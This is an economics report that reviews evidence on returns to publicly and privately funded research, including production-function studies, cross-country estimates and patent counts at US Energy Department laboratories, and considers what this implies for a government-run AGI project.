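# Economic Evidence on the Productivity of Public and Private Research and Development, and What It Implies for a State-Run AGI Effort

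## Who pays for research, who performs it, and what output per dollar means

Research and development, or "research" for short, is systematic work that adds to knowledge or finds new uses for it. Governments and companies both pay for a great deal of it, and economists have tried for half a century to find out who gets more for the money. The same question now applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Private companies lead the attempt to build one. Whether a government project would get there sooner depends partly on how much money, computing power and talent it could assemble, and partly on how much it would get out of each dollar. The economics of research is most useful for judging the second factor.

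"Public versus private" combines two comparisons, one between the funders that pay for research and one between the performers that carry it out. An aerospace company that designs an aircraft to a government order is a private performer with a public funder. This arrangement is common. American companies performed $32 billion of federally funded research in 2023, $19 billion of it in aerospace, according to *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal agency that surveys research spending. Economists have found that company money earned more than federal money, but companies did the work in both cases. The finding therefore compares funders and is not evidence about laboratories that the state runs itself.

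Five arrangements cover most of the ground:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who performs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-service laboratory | Government | Government employees | The US Naval Research Laboratory |
| Contractor-run laboratory | Government, which also owns the site | A company, university or nonprofit under contract | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| University grant | Government | University staff and students | A National Institutes of Health grant to a medical school |
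| Company under contract ("contracted research") | Government | A company | An aerospace firm developing a military aircraft |
| Company with its own money ("company-funded research") | The company | The same company | A drug maker testing its own compound |

The contractor-run laboratories are the hardest to classify as public or private. NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* reports that the United States has 41 of them, which spent $31.8 billion on research in fiscal 2025. Sandia and Los Alamos were the largest. The federal government funded 98% of this spending, but private organisations run the laboratories. The civil-service laboratories are not purely governmental either. NCSES's *R&D Performance within Federal Facilities Totaled $49.1 Billion in FY 2024* (2025) reports that $15.0 billion of the $49.1 billion total went to contractors working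 on site.

An AGI effort is state-run if a government sets its direction and budget, regardless of who employs the staff. Such an effort could take any of the four government-funded forms, so evidence about civil servants and evidence about contractors apply to different versions of it.

### American research in 1964 and 2024

NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) divides R&D into three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge without a particular use in mind. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical purpose. Development uses existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes.

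The United States spent an estimated $993 billion on all three in 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. The table below compares 2024 with 1964, when the space race had raised the federal share to its peak. The 2024 shares by funder and performer come from the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), and the 1964 shares are calculated from the dollar amounts in NCSES's *U.S. R&D expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*.

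| Share of all US research | 1964 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government pays | 67% | 19% |
| Companies pay | 31% | 75% |
| Federal laboratories perform (contractor-run ones included) | 22% | 8% |
| Companies perform | 68% | 77% |
| Universities perform | 7% | 11% |
| Basic research | 13% | 15% |
| Applied research | 22% | 18% |
| Development | 65% | 67% |

Companies performed most American research in both 1964 and 2024, but business replaced the federal government as the main funder. Federal money paid for more than half of the research inside American companies in 1964 and only 5% in 2024. Older studies of contracted research therefore describe a period when government contracts were a normal part of corporate research rather than a specialty of a few industries.

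In constant 2017 dollars, federal research funding rose from $78 billion in 1964 to $148 billion in 2024, while company funding rose from $36 billion to $592 billion. But the federal money that companies received fell from $45 billion to $28 billion. Companies performed 57% of federally funded research in 1964 and 19% in 2024, while the share performed by universities rose from 8% to 31%, according to NCSES data.

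The split of spending between basic research, applied research and development looks very stable, though NCSES has changed how it estimates the split more than once, so small differences mean little. The roles of government, companies and universities are clearer. The federal government is the largest funder of basic research, at 40%, followed by companies at 34%, and universities perform nearly half of it. In 2024, companies performed 91% of development and, according to a corrected figure from NCSES (2026), 65% of applied research.

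All these figures are less precise than they look. For 2009, federal agencies reported committing $53 billion to research in companies, while the companies reported about $40 billion of federal research money. NCSES says better survey methods and new definitions have since made the discrepancy less apparent. But a historical study using the agencies' 2009 figure would put spending about a third higher than one using the companies' figure.

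### Output, returns and productivity

Output per dollar is what a research body produces, by some stated measure, divided by what it spends. A laboratory that spends $10 million and obtains five patents produces one patent per $2 million. Choosing the right figure for either output or spending is difficult. Patents are a reasonable measure for companies that sell products, and papers for universities, but a laboratory doing secret military work may have few of either to show.

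Reported research spending also depends on what is counted as research. In fiscal 2024, Idaho National Laboratory began to count all its work as research except manufacturing and security projects. According to NCSES, the change contributed to a one-year rise of $964 million in the laboratory's reported research spending. It would have lowered the laboratory's patents per research dollar even if the work itself had stayed the same. In 2023, some companies excluded expenses that did not meet the official definition of research, which made their research look cheaper.

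Economists usually prefer to measure a gain in money, as a yearly return. If a company spends an extra $1 million developing a new battery and its own profits rise by $200,000 a year as a result, the *private return* is 20%. Rivals may also learn from the design, and customers may get cheaper cars. If those gains are worth another $300,000 a year, that $300,000 is a *spillover*, a benefit to people who neither paid for the research nor performed it. The *social return* counts everyone's gains, including the company's, so in this example it is 50%.

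Public money can also change what companies spend on research. Say the government pays for $1 million of research at the battery company. If the company then adds $300,000 of its own, perhaps because the public work has opened up a promising line, the public money has *crowded in* private money, and total research spending rises by $1.3 million. If the company instead cuts its own research budget by $400,000 because the state is paying for work it would have done anyway, the public money has *crowded out* private money, and the total rises by only $600,000.

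Most studies of whole industries or countries use *total factor productivity* as their measure. It grows when output rises by more than additional labour, machines and materials can explain. If a factory's output rises by 10% while its combined inputs rise by 4%, its total factor productivity rises by about 6%. Across American non-farm businesses, total factor productivity rose 8% from 2017 to 2024, according to the National Science Board.

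Many studies report an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another, rather than a return or a count of patents. If 1% more accumulated research goes with 0.06% more output, the elasticity is 0.06. Converting that into a return requires knowing how much research has already accumulated. For a company that produces $1 billion a year and has accumulated research worth $200 million, 1% more research costs $2 million and brings in $600,000 a year, a return of 30%. At a company with the same output and twice the accumulated research, the same elasticity gives a return of 15%. So a higher elasticity for private research than for public research would not by itself show that private research has a higher return, because there may simply be more private research.

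Returns in this sense measure the gain from one more dollar, while output per dollar is usually an average over the whole budget. The two can differ a good deal because a sensible funder pays for the best proposals first, so a laboratory's past average is a poor guide to what it would produce with a sudden large increase in funding. In *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, the economist Matt Clancy describes a study by Park, Lee and Kim that compared medical research the National Institutes of Health funded from its normal budget with research it funded from an unexpected increase after the 2008 financial crisis. The additional research had publication outcomes between 7% and 43% worse, depending on the measure.

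### Why national accounts cannot settle the matter

The national accounts, the statistics behind gross domestic product, do not measure the productivity of public research. Statisticians value what a company sells at the price buyers pay. Most of what a government produces has no price, so they value it at what it cost: salaries, materials, and wear on buildings and equipment. If a state laboratory with a steady budget of $100 million doubled its discoveries in a year, its output in the accounts would be $100 million both before and after. The figure would be the same if it had discovered nothing. Output divided by cost therefore equals one by construction, however productive the laboratory is.

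The productivity series for the American non-farm business sector avoids the problem by excluding general government and nonprofit institutions. Economists therefore look for the effects of public research outside government. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, measure the government's accumulated research at its inflation-adjusted cost and test whether businesses become more productive some years after it grows. This approach is reasonable, but it leaves out benefits that never reach a business. A better weapon, for instance, may be exactly what the government wanted without raising private-sector productivity.

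The accounts also classify research by who paid for it. In the data Fieldhouse and Mertens use, government research includes contract work at companies and universities as well as the work of contractor-run laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore. A study using these totals can compare funders, but it cannot show whether civil servants or company engineers did more with the money.

### Different work, different output

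Even with a perfect measure of output, comparisons of public and private research would have a selection problem, because governments and companies attempt different research. A company weighs a project's cost against its own gains and has no reason to count the gains to its rivals and customers. Clancy points out that a government can count those gains and recovers part of them through taxes.

Suppose one project costs $1 million and would bring its performer $800,000 and everyone else $2 million. A company turns it down, and a government pays for it. A second project costs the same but would bring its performer $1.5 million and everyone else $200,000, so a company funds it. Private research looks almost twice as productive if we compare what the performers earned, but public research is well ahead if we count all the benefits. Both differences come entirely from the projects, and the two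 teams may be equally good.

Spending roughly follows this sorting. According to the National Science Board, basic research made up 24% of federal research and development commitments in fiscal 2024 and 6% of the research and development companies performed in 2023. Clancy considers 20 years a reasonable estimate of the lag from basic science to technology, so a study that follows projects for ten years will miss most of what basic research produces. The contrast between federal and company spending is only partial, because nearly half of federal commitments go to development, mostly for defence, where the government is buying something for its own use that has few other customers.

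Agencies also choose different performers for different tasks. In the preliminary fiscal 2025 figures from NCSES's *Preliminary federal obligations for research and experimental development, by agency and performer*, the Energy Department's Office of Science, a large funder of physics and other basic science, committed $6.7 billion, 93% of it to contractor-run laboratories. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, which works on warship reactors, committed 93% of its money to companies. If the companies produced more patents per dollar than the laboratories, the reason might be that reactor parts are easier to patent than findings in particle physics.

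Selection can also make public research look more productive than it is. Economists have found high social returns to public research, but these may come more from the choice of subject than from skill in running laboratories. Studies deserve the most weight when they hold the task fixed or use cases where something close to chance decided who got the money.

AGI is an exception to the usual pattern, in which the state pays for research that companies neglect. American companies already performed $65 billion of AI research in 2023, according to the National Science Board. A state project would attempt the same task as the private labs at the same time, and raw totals for public and private research are a particularly poor guide to how two performers would do at the same task.

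This report therefore takes the evidence in pieces, from narrow to wide. It starts with what research earns for the company that performs it, depending on who paid. It then compares what government laboratories and companies produce per dollar, and examines how companies do under government contract. It next covers whether public money raises or lowers what companies spend on research themselves, which has to be clear before adding up the spillovers to the rest of the economy. Whole state projects and races between public and private teams follow, because they involve urgency, scale and a single goal, which averages leave out. AGI comes last, because that problem depends on both efficiency and how much each side has to spend.

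## Estimating the return on research by who paid for it

Most estimates of the return on research by funding source come from the production-function method. A production function is an equation that relates a company's output to its labour, machinery and other inputs. Economists add past research to the inputs and estimate how much output rises with it. *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth* (Griliches, 1998; first published in 1979) laid out the method and many of its weaknesses. The main alternative was the case study, which followed one invention in detail, but case studies tend to cover famous successes. The production-function method counts all of a company's research spending, including what it spent on failures, but relies on correlations.

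### How the method works

Research can affect output for years, so economists start by adding up past spending. They treat it like a stock of machinery that gradually wears out:

K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t−1) + R(t)

Here K(t) is the research stock in year t, R(t) is that year's research spending adjusted for inflation, and δ is the depreciation rate, the share of the stock that loses its value each year. A common choice for δ is 15%. A company that starts with a stock of $100 million and spends $20 million on research ends the year with $105 million, of which $85 million is older research and $20 million is new. Research stops earning money as rivals copy it or invent something better, even though the knowledge itself remains.

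The stock then goes into the production function:

Q = A × e^(λt) × C^β × L^(1−β) × K^α

Q is the company's output, C its machinery and buildings, L its labour and K its research stock. A is a constant that sets the general level of productivity. The term e^(λt) represents growth from all other causes at a rate of λ a year, where t is the year and e is the base of natural logarithms. The exponents are elasticities, and α is the elasticity of output with respect to research. The exponents on C and L add up to one, on the assumption that doubling both would double output.

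Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log Q = log A + λt + β log C + (1−β) log L + α log K

A regression finds the values of α, β and λ that best fit the data on hundreds of companies. The return on research is then α × Q/K, the elasticity multiplied by the ratio of output to the research stock.

Many studies use a shortcut that avoids building the stock. Griliches and Lichtenberg (1998), in *R&D and Productivity Growth at the Industry Level*, which first appeared in 1984, show how it works. Research adds α × (change in K)/K to productivity growth. Since the return, ρ, equals α × Q/K, this is the same as ρ × (change in K)/Q. If depreciation is small enough to ignore, the change in K is simply the year's research spending, which gives:

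Productivity growth = λ + ρ × R/Q

Suppose one company spends 4% of its sales on research and another spends 2%. If the return is 30%, productivity at the first company should grow 0.6 percentage points a year faster than at the second.

To compare sources of funds, economists can put company-funded and federally funded research into this equation separately and estimate a return for each. They can also estimate how much more a company dollar counts than a federal one. Let π be the premium on company money and s the company-funded share of all research. Effective research is then R × (1 + πs), which adds roughly α log R + απs to the logarithm of output. So the regression includes log R and s, and dividing the coefficient on s by α gives the premium.

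### What American companies earned

*Productivity, R&D, and Basic Research at the Firm Level in the 1970s* (Griliches 1998, first published in 1986) applied the weighting approach to about 1,000 of the largest American manufacturers. The data covered 1957 to 1977 and came from a government research survey matched to census records. The period suits the comparison because the federal government was still paying for a large part of corporate research.

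Research as a whole earned a high return, between 33% and 62% depending on the year and the sample, and company-funded research earned more than federally funded research. In one set of 1972 estimates, the coefficient was 0.247 on the company-funded share and 0.135 on the research stock. Dividing the first by the second gives a premium of about 180% for company-funded research. In 1977 the coefficients were 0.044 and 0.089, for a premium of about 50%. Griliches gave the range as 50% to 180%.

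At a premium of 50%, a company dollar counts as much as $1.50 of federal money, so a federal dollar is worth 67 cents of company money (1/1.5). At a premium of 180%, a federal dollar is worth 36 cents (1/2.8).

These figures are rough. The formula for the premium is an approximation that works well only when the premium is small, so it is unreliable at 180%. The 1977 coefficient on the company share also has a standard error almost twice its size, so those data are compatible with no premium. The result is clearest in a group of 386 older, more established companies.

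A more basic worry is that successful companies have more money to spend on their own research, so the causation may run the other way. Griliches therefore also looked at how fast productivity grew within each company from 1966 to 1977, which removes any fixed advantage a company had from the start. The premium on company money remained in a sample of 911 companies. It was less robust when he estimated it separately for 19 industries, with more than half of the coefficients positive but only four statistically significant. When he used profits instead of productivity, the advantage of company money largely disappeared after he allowed for differences between industries.

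There was also a sign that federal money contributed to productivity. Growth in total research predicted productivity slightly better than growth in company-funded research did. If federal money had contributed nothing, company-funded research should have been the better predictor.

*The Impact of R&D Investment on Productivity* (Lichtenberg and Siegel, working paper 1989, journal article 1991) used better data. Its sample covered more than 2,000 companies from 1972 to 1985, including many small private ones, and accounted for 84% of the research American companies performed in 1976. Earlier studies had usually treated each company as operating in a single industry. Lichtenberg and Siegel had records for individual plants, so they could adjust each part of a diversified company's output for price changes in its own industry. They also measured each company's research spending against its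 industry's average.

Lichtenberg and Siegel estimated a return of 13.2% on research as a whole, 35.3% on company-funded research and 2.6% on federally funded research. The 2.6% was not statistically different from zero. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 30% to 41% for company-funded research and from about −4% to 9% for federally funded research, so noisy data alone does not explain the gap. When they dropped the most influential outliers, the gap narrowed but remained large, with returns of 29.2% on company-funded research and 7.3% on federally funded research.

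They also split the companies into three groups of equal size:

| Company size | Return on company-funded research | Return on federally funded research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 224 employees | 23.8% | 7.3% (not significant) |
| 224 to 779 employees | 39.7% | 1.7% (not significant) |
| 780 employees or more | 41.2% | −3.1% (not significant) |

Larger companies earned more on their own research, perhaps because they can keep more of the benefits. Lichtenberg and Siegel also concluded that federal research did more for small companies, but the evidence for this is weak because none of the three federal estimates differs reliably from zero.

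Their estimate of the return on basic research, 133.8% a year, is a reason to be careful with all these numbers. Applied research and development had no significant return. A company earning 134% would get its money back in nine months and should want to do far more basic research, yet the companies in the sample spent only 0.1% to 0.2% of their sales on it. Griliches had also found a premium of several hundred percent on basic research, and pointed out that companies may do it because they are already prosperous enough to afford it. If so, the regression partly measures differences between companies that do basic research and those that don't. The same could be true of company-funded research, because companies that rely on government contracts differ from those that sell to consumers in many ways besides their research.

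Whole industries show a similar gap. Griliches and Lichtenberg studied 27 manufacturing industries and found that the return on privately financed research rose from 9% to 20% and then 34% over three successive periods between 1959 and 1976. Government-financed research had no significant effect in any period. The three studies do not independently confirm one another, because they all took their research figures from the same government survey programme and measured the results of research through the sales of the companies or industries that performed it.

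### Why contracted research looks unproductive

Measuring research results by sales is a serious problem when the government is the customer. Griliches noted that companies sell most of the direct output of federally funded research back to the government at "cost plus", meaning the government pays the cost of the work plus a fee.

Suppose a company with $100 million in sales and $90 million in costs wins a contract to develop a military radar. It spends $10 million on the work and receives $10.8 million. During the contract, its sales rise to $110.8 million and its costs to $100 million, so the ratio of sales to costs hardly changes. When the contract ends, sales and costs return to their earlier levels. These figures are the same whether the new radar has twice the range of the old one or never works.

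Now suppose the company spends $10 million of its own money on a civilian radar, and the product adds $3 million a year to sales with the same staff and machines. Measured productivity rises, and a regression would show a return of about 30% on the company's research and zero on the government's, even if the engineers were equally good at both jobs.

The method can detect only the side benefits of contracted research within the company, such as when an engineer learns something on a military project and later uses it on a commercial one. Griliches thought the regressions were detecting such effects, and saw no reason to expect them to match the gains from research that a company had aimed at its own profits. On this reading, the 2.6% that Lichtenberg and Siegel found estimates what companies gained by using lessons from government work elsewhere in the business, not the government's return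 on its spending.

Price statistics make the problem worse. To find out whether an industry is producing more or just charging more, statisticians divide its sales by a price index. A good index treats a faster laptop at the same price as a price cut. In the 1979 essay, Griliches pointed out that no such index existed for military aircraft or radar. Statisticians adjusted defence purchases by their cost, so measured productivity in these industries should show almost no growth even if the research was a great success, as with a state laboratory in the national accounts. Lichtenberg and Siegel make the same point about defence and space, and say that their result does not necessarily mean federally funded research is unproductive.

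Even a useful civilian product can fail to raise measured productivity. Griliches imagined that NASA invents a more sensitive colour film and lets any manufacturer use it free of charge. The old film sold 8,000 rolls at $1 each. The new one costs the same to make, so competition keeps the price at $1, and photographers buy 10,000 rolls because it is better. The industry's costs and revenue both rise by a quarter, so the statistics show no gain in productivity. If a private inventor had patented the same film, the inventor could have charged well above $1, and the statistics would have shown a large gain even though photographers would have been worse off.

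The figures for company-funded research leave out spillovers to customers and other companies. They also include sales that a company takes from its rivals, which are a gain to the company but not to the economy.

These studies measure what research is worth to the company that performs it. They provide fairly convincing evidence that companies gain much more from research they choose and pay for themselves than from research they do for the government. They do not measure what the research was worth to the government or to society. A company that built AGI under a cost-plus contract and handed it over to the government could show the same near-zero return.

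The measurement problem removes most of the case against contracted research, but it does not show that the research is productive. A contractor that wasted the money would have the same near-zero measured return as one that delivered an excellent radar. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as what happens to firms after they win federal contracts, or how productivity responds across the economy.

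The industries in which the gap appears give some support to the measurement explanation. Griliches found a significant premium on company money in four industries. Two of them, aircraft and electronics, received most of the federal funds and sold a great deal to the military. This is the pattern one would expect if military output was mismeasured, but it does not settle the matter, because contracts in these industries may also have been unusually wasteful.

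### Comparing countries

National data avoid part of the problem because they include spillovers between companies. They also cover research by government laboratories and universities, which company records leave out.

In *From R&D to Productivity Growth*, Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie (2003) related total factor productivity in 16 wealthy countries from 1980 to 1998 to separate stocks of research performed by business and by public institutions. In the long run, 1% more business research was associated with 0.13% higher productivity, and 1% more public research with 0.17%.

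The higher figure for public research, 0.17% against 0.13% for business research, does not show that public research was more productive. Business researchers' salaries and equipment are already among the inputs in the productivity figures, so the 0.13% is mostly a gain beyond the normal return on those inputs, while the 0.17% is closer to the full effect of public research on business. However, most rich countries have accumulated less public research than business research, and the same elasticity implies a higher return per dollar on a smaller stock.

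Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie found that business research had a weaker effect on productivity in countries where the government paid for more of it. When they separated defence from civilian funding, only defence funding had this negative effect, and civilian funding had a weak positive one. They suggest that procurement is the reason, because a company doing military research often does not own the result and cannot freely use it in other products. This fits Griliches's explanation for American companies and counts against the idea that research gets worse whenever the government pays.

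Public research had a larger effect where universities did more of it and a smaller one where more of the public budget went to defence. The weaker result for government laboratories may be weak evidence about their efficiency, because much of their work concerns health, the environment and defence, where success often does not raise business productivity.

However, the overall estimate for public research is fragile because it depends on the choice of model. When Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie ran a simpler regression on yearly growth rates, the effect of public research fell to 0.015% and was no longer significant. They argue, plausibly, that public research works slowly and that yearly changes mostly capture short-run effects.

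van Elk, ter Weel and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the Returns to Public R&D Investments*, set out to see how much that choice matters. They collected data on 22 countries from 1963 to 2011 and ran several standard models. Like the long-run estimates above, theirs are for research that public institutions perform, regardless of who pays for it.

| Model | What it explains | Elasticity for public research |
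|---|---|---|
| Basic production function | Output | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Basic production function | Total factor productivity | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Error-correction model, which separates short-run from long-run effects | Output | −0.13 |
| Error-correction model | Total factor productivity | −0.29 |
| Translog model, in which the effect of each input depends on the amounts of the others | Output | −0.16 |
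| Model with added variables for public capital, foreign investment and high-tech trade | Total factor productivity | 0.04 |

Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie had also used an error-correction model to get their positive 0.17. With more countries and a longer period, the estimate turned negative. According to van Elk and colleagues, Khan and Luintel had already tried the same model in 2006 on newer data, with a few changes to the list of countries, and failed to reproduce the 0.17. Khan and Luintel then added variables such as public infrastructure and foreign investment, and obtained a positive elasticity of 0.21.

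This instability arises mainly because large economies have more of every input. In the data of van Elk and colleagues, a country's stock of public research has a correlation of 0.95 with its stock of private research, and 0.96 with physical capital and with employment. When inputs rise and fall together this closely, the data contain very little information about which of them raised output, and a small change in the regression model can shift the estimated effect from one input to another. Using changes over time instead of levels reduces these correlations, but public research budgets change slowly, which leaves little variation to study.

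The added variables are available only from 1981 and are missing for Greece, Iceland and New Zealand, so including them shrinks the sample from 967 observations to 584. The positive estimate in the last row of the table could therefore come from the better model, the later period or the different set of countries.

These studies apply the same 15% depreciation rate to public and private research in their main estimates. At that rate, a dollar of research counts for 4 cents after 20 years, which is about how long Clancy expects basic science to take to reach technology. Griliches thought that public research probably had longer lags and lost its value more slowly, but he did not know where evidence on the right rates would come from. Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie report that using other rates made little difference to their results.

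Van Elk and colleagues warn against reading their estimates as causal, which seems right for the negative figures as much as the positive ones. The cross-country studies provide some evidence that defence contracts do less for measured productivity than civilian funding does, but they are a poor guide to whether public or private research is more productive overall.

### Spotting the error in a new study

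A study that finds low returns on public research may be repeating the mistake with contracted research. Several details usually give it away:

- The outcome is the performer's own sales, profits or productivity, but the government bought the work. The result is then about the performer's gain, even if the authors simply call it "the return on public research".
- Most of the public money went to defence, space or health, and the authors do not show what happens without those industries.
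- The price index for the industry follows costs and takes no account of quality. A better product then counts as no improvement.
- The title or summary refers to "public research", but the data cover only companies working under government contract, not government laboratories.
- The authors treat "not statistically significant" as "zero". The margin of error shows whether the data rule out a worthwhile return or are just too noisy to detect one.
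- In a comparison of countries, the authors report only one model. A finding deserves more trust if it has the same sign in levels and in growth rates, and if it survives added variables on an unchanged sample.

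## Comparing government laboratories and companies by output per dollar

Government laboratories have no sales, so regressions on company accounts leave them out. Economists usually compare them with companies by counting the patents or papers each produces per dollar. A fair comparison is hard to make, and many published ratios are not fair.

### Choosing and adjusting the measure

A comparison of output per dollar should use an output that both government laboratories and companies want to produce. Scientists at public laboratories often build their careers on papers, while companies may prefer to keep their findings from rivals. Patents are closer to a shared goal, but companies take out some of them for business strategy rather than to protect a new invention, as Lewin noted in *Driving Innovation from Federal Investments* (2014), written testimony to a US Senate committee. A state AGI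 project that kept its methods secret would score close to zero on both papers and patents, even if its research was going well.

The laboratory and the company should also work in the same field, do the same type of research, and have had time to produce results. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year and files five patents. If its budget doubles and the new money takes three years to produce patents, its patents per dollar will immediately halve, even if its research is as productive as before. This delay makes growing organisations look less productive than they are, and shrinking ones more productive.

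Simple counts treat all patents as equal, though their value varies. *Patenting Prosperity* (Rothwell, Lobo and colleagues, 2013), a Brookings Institution study of American patents, reports that owners let 16% of patents lapse after four years rather than pay a $900 fee. Researchers usually correct for this by counting how many later patents cite each one. These citation counts must then be adjusted for field and age. Software patents filed in the early 1990s drew an average of 18.9 citations within eight years, compared with 6.6 for transport patents. Citation counts also miss any use of an invention that doesn't lead to another patent, such as a factory adopting a better process.

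Licences are a stricter test, because a company usually has to pay for one. But the income can take a decade to arrive, and it depends on how well the laboratory protected the invention. According to a report published by NIST, the federal standards institute, a newly patented invention raises an agency's yearly licence income if it is also patented abroad. Without foreign protection it adds much less, and at three of the eight agencies analysed, income fell.

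None of these measures captures every way science reaches industry. *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) linked 27 years of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to patents. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, but 30% led to an article that a patent later cited.

### Patents at the Department of Energy's laboratories

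Jaffe and Lerner (2001), in *Reinventing public R&D*, made most of these adjustments. They studied 23 contractor-run laboratories owned by the US Department of Energy, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, over the years 1977 to 1997. They compared the laboratories with universities, so the study is only indirect evidence on how laboratories compare with companies.

The laboratories' patents were hard to count. A patent belonging to the University of California could come from the Berkeley campus or from Livermore, which the university ran for the government, and the patent record often didn't show which. Jaffe and Lerner started with the department's list of 6,479 patents and matched them to laboratories by contract number, owner and the inventor's home. They dropped 1,523 that they could not tie to laboratory research. Of the rest, 42% belonged to someone other than the government,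 so counting only government-owned patents would have missed a large part of the laboratories' output.

Before 1980 the laboratories had little reason to patent, because contractors rarely received the rights to their inventions and companies rarely got exclusive licences. Between 1980 and 1989 Congress made it part of the laboratories' job to pass technology to industry, and gave contractors more control over patents. The department began to take this seriously around 1987.

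The laboratories' successful patent applications rose from about 200 in 1981 to more than 450 in 1993, while their research spending fell from $5.0 billion to $4.3 billion in 1995 dollars. Patents per $100 million therefore rose from about 4 to more than 10. Universities were patenting more too, but the laboratories caught up, and by 1993 the two had about the same number of patents per research dollar. This comparison slightly favors the laboratories because basic research yields fewer patents, and it made up about two-thirds of university research but just over 40% of research at federal contractor-run laboratories as a whole.

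Jaffe and Lerner checked quality by comparing each laboratory's citations with the number expected for patents of the same technology and year. Universities had increased their patenting partly by patenting weaker inventions. Their patents drew many more citations than comparable ones until about 1985, but that lead was gone by the late 1980s. Laboratory patents started with slightly fewer citations than average and did not decline. Laboratories may still have lowered their standards somewhat, because in years when a laboratory patented more than usual, its patents averaged fewer citations.

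It is less clear that the laboratories became more inventive. Their staff reported 1,627 inventions in 1963 and 1,665 in 1991, although the definition may have changed in between. The similar totals suggest that the reforms mainly changed what the laboratories did with their inventions. If so, patents per dollar partly measure how hard an organisation tries to patent, and the ratio, which more than doubled in 12 years while the budget shrank, is a poor measure of research skill.

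The laboratories matched universities in patents but produced less commercial value, as measured by licence income. In the 1999 working-paper version, *Privatizing R&D*, Jaffe and Lerner note that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent less than 12% as much on research as the 13 leading laboratories together, but earned $21.2 million from licences in 1997 against their $7.5 million, or more than 20 times as much per research dollar. The true gap is probably smaller, because MIT is far from a typical university and its income may have come from much older inventions.

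### Who runs the laboratory

The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory shows how much the operating contract can matter. In 1994 the Department of Energy replaced the company running it with a group led by Lockheed. Lockheed gave up several million dollars of its yearly fee in return for a share of licence income, starting at 20% and rising to 35%. It hired licensing staff from industry, and a partner promised a $10 million fund for new companies.

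| Idaho laboratory | 1992 | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | 11 | 24 | 46 | 61 |
| Licence income (1995 dollars) | $7,000 | $97,000 | $207,000 | $386,000 |
| New companies | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Part of the growth came before Lockheed arrived, when the previous contractor was trying to keep the job. The deal was also bad for Lockheed, which had received only about $130,000 in royalties by the end of fiscal 1997, a few percent of the fees it had given up. In 1998 the department put the contract out to bid again. It rated the licensing work highly but was unhappy with Lockheed's worker safety record and its failure to carry out a clean-up project at the agreed price, neither of which a patent count would show.

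Across all the laboratories, those run by universities produced more patents than those run by companies or other organisations, after allowing for size and type of research. Jaffe and Lerner say they produced almost twice as many, but the coefficient in their logarithmic regression, 1.02, implies nearly three times as many (e^1.02 is about 2.8). This estimate could reflect other differences between the laboratories. A second estimate, designed to remove some of that bias, gave a coefficient of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.69, so the true difference could easily be zero.

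The evidence on changing contractors is also thin. Jaffe and Lerner looked at the period from two years before a change to two years after it, which gave them only 15 laboratory-years. Laboratories did not patent more in these periods, but their patents drew one or two more citations each. When the regression compared each laboratory only with itself, the effect shrank to about one citation and was no longer statistically significant. The causation may also run the other way, since Idaho's old contractor lost its job partly because it had been bad at transferring technology to industry.

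The study provides good evidence that contractor-run government laboratories respond to incentives, but weak evidence about which kind of contractor is best. It covers only one agency and no laboratories staffed by civil servants. Jaffe and Lerner also did not examine whether the commercial work helped or harmed the laboratories' main missions, such as nuclear weapons.

### Why more money went with many more papers

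Papers measure the output of basic science better than patents do. At federally funded research centres, a 10% increase in research spending, after inflation, was associated with an increase of between 15.5% and 21.5% in peer-reviewed papers a year later. If the extra spending caused the increase, doubling a laboratory's budget would roughly triple or quadruple its papers. Research funders usually see output grow more slowly than spending, because they fund the best projects first.

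The one-year lag is a reason to doubt that the extra money produced the extra papers. Scientists need time to hire people, run experiments, write up results and get through peer review, so most of the papers that appear in a given year come from older spending. We would see a strong link at a one-year lag if growing laboratories were gaining both money and papers for some other reason, such as a popular field or a new research facility that Congress had approved years earlier. Success can also attract money. The statistical model controls for changes that affect all laboratories in the same year, but not for changes like these at a single laboratory.

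A second estimate from the same data makes the causal reading even harder to accept. In it, an extra $1 million of accumulated research yields an average of 93 papers a year, with significant results for individual laboratories ranging from about 1 to 400. At 93 papers, each would cost less than $11,000, roughly a month of one scientist's pay. A similar calculation for NIST's own laboratory, where the staff are government employees, gave 7.3 papers for an extra $10 million, less than a hundredth as many per dollar. Differences in management could hardly explain so large a gap. The model's estimates probably include papers that the extra money did not produce.

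The result is therefore best read as a correlation. A causal estimate would require budget changes unrelated to a laboratory's prospects and a count of papers weighted by importance. Even then, it would not show whether laboratories do better than companies, because companies have good reasons not to publish.

### What a patent costs

Ratios for whole agencies are more common than careful studies, and easier to get wrong. *Study of Patents Shows Importance of Fed-Funded Research* (2015), from the Washington think tank ITIF, put the cost of a patent at $3.1 million for NIH research and $3.5 million for private research. It reported only 2 to 3 patents per $100 million for the Defense Department and NASA, or $33 million to $50 million per patent, about ten times the private cost.

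ITIF's figure of $3.1 million per patent for the NIH appears to be a mistake. ITIF was summarising *Patents as Proxies Revisited*, a report by the research organisation Battelle. SSTI, a group that follows technology policy, gives the report's figure for the NIH as $16.9 million per patent. The most productive NIH institute in the report spent $4 million per patent, so the average for the whole NIH could not be as low as $3.1 million.

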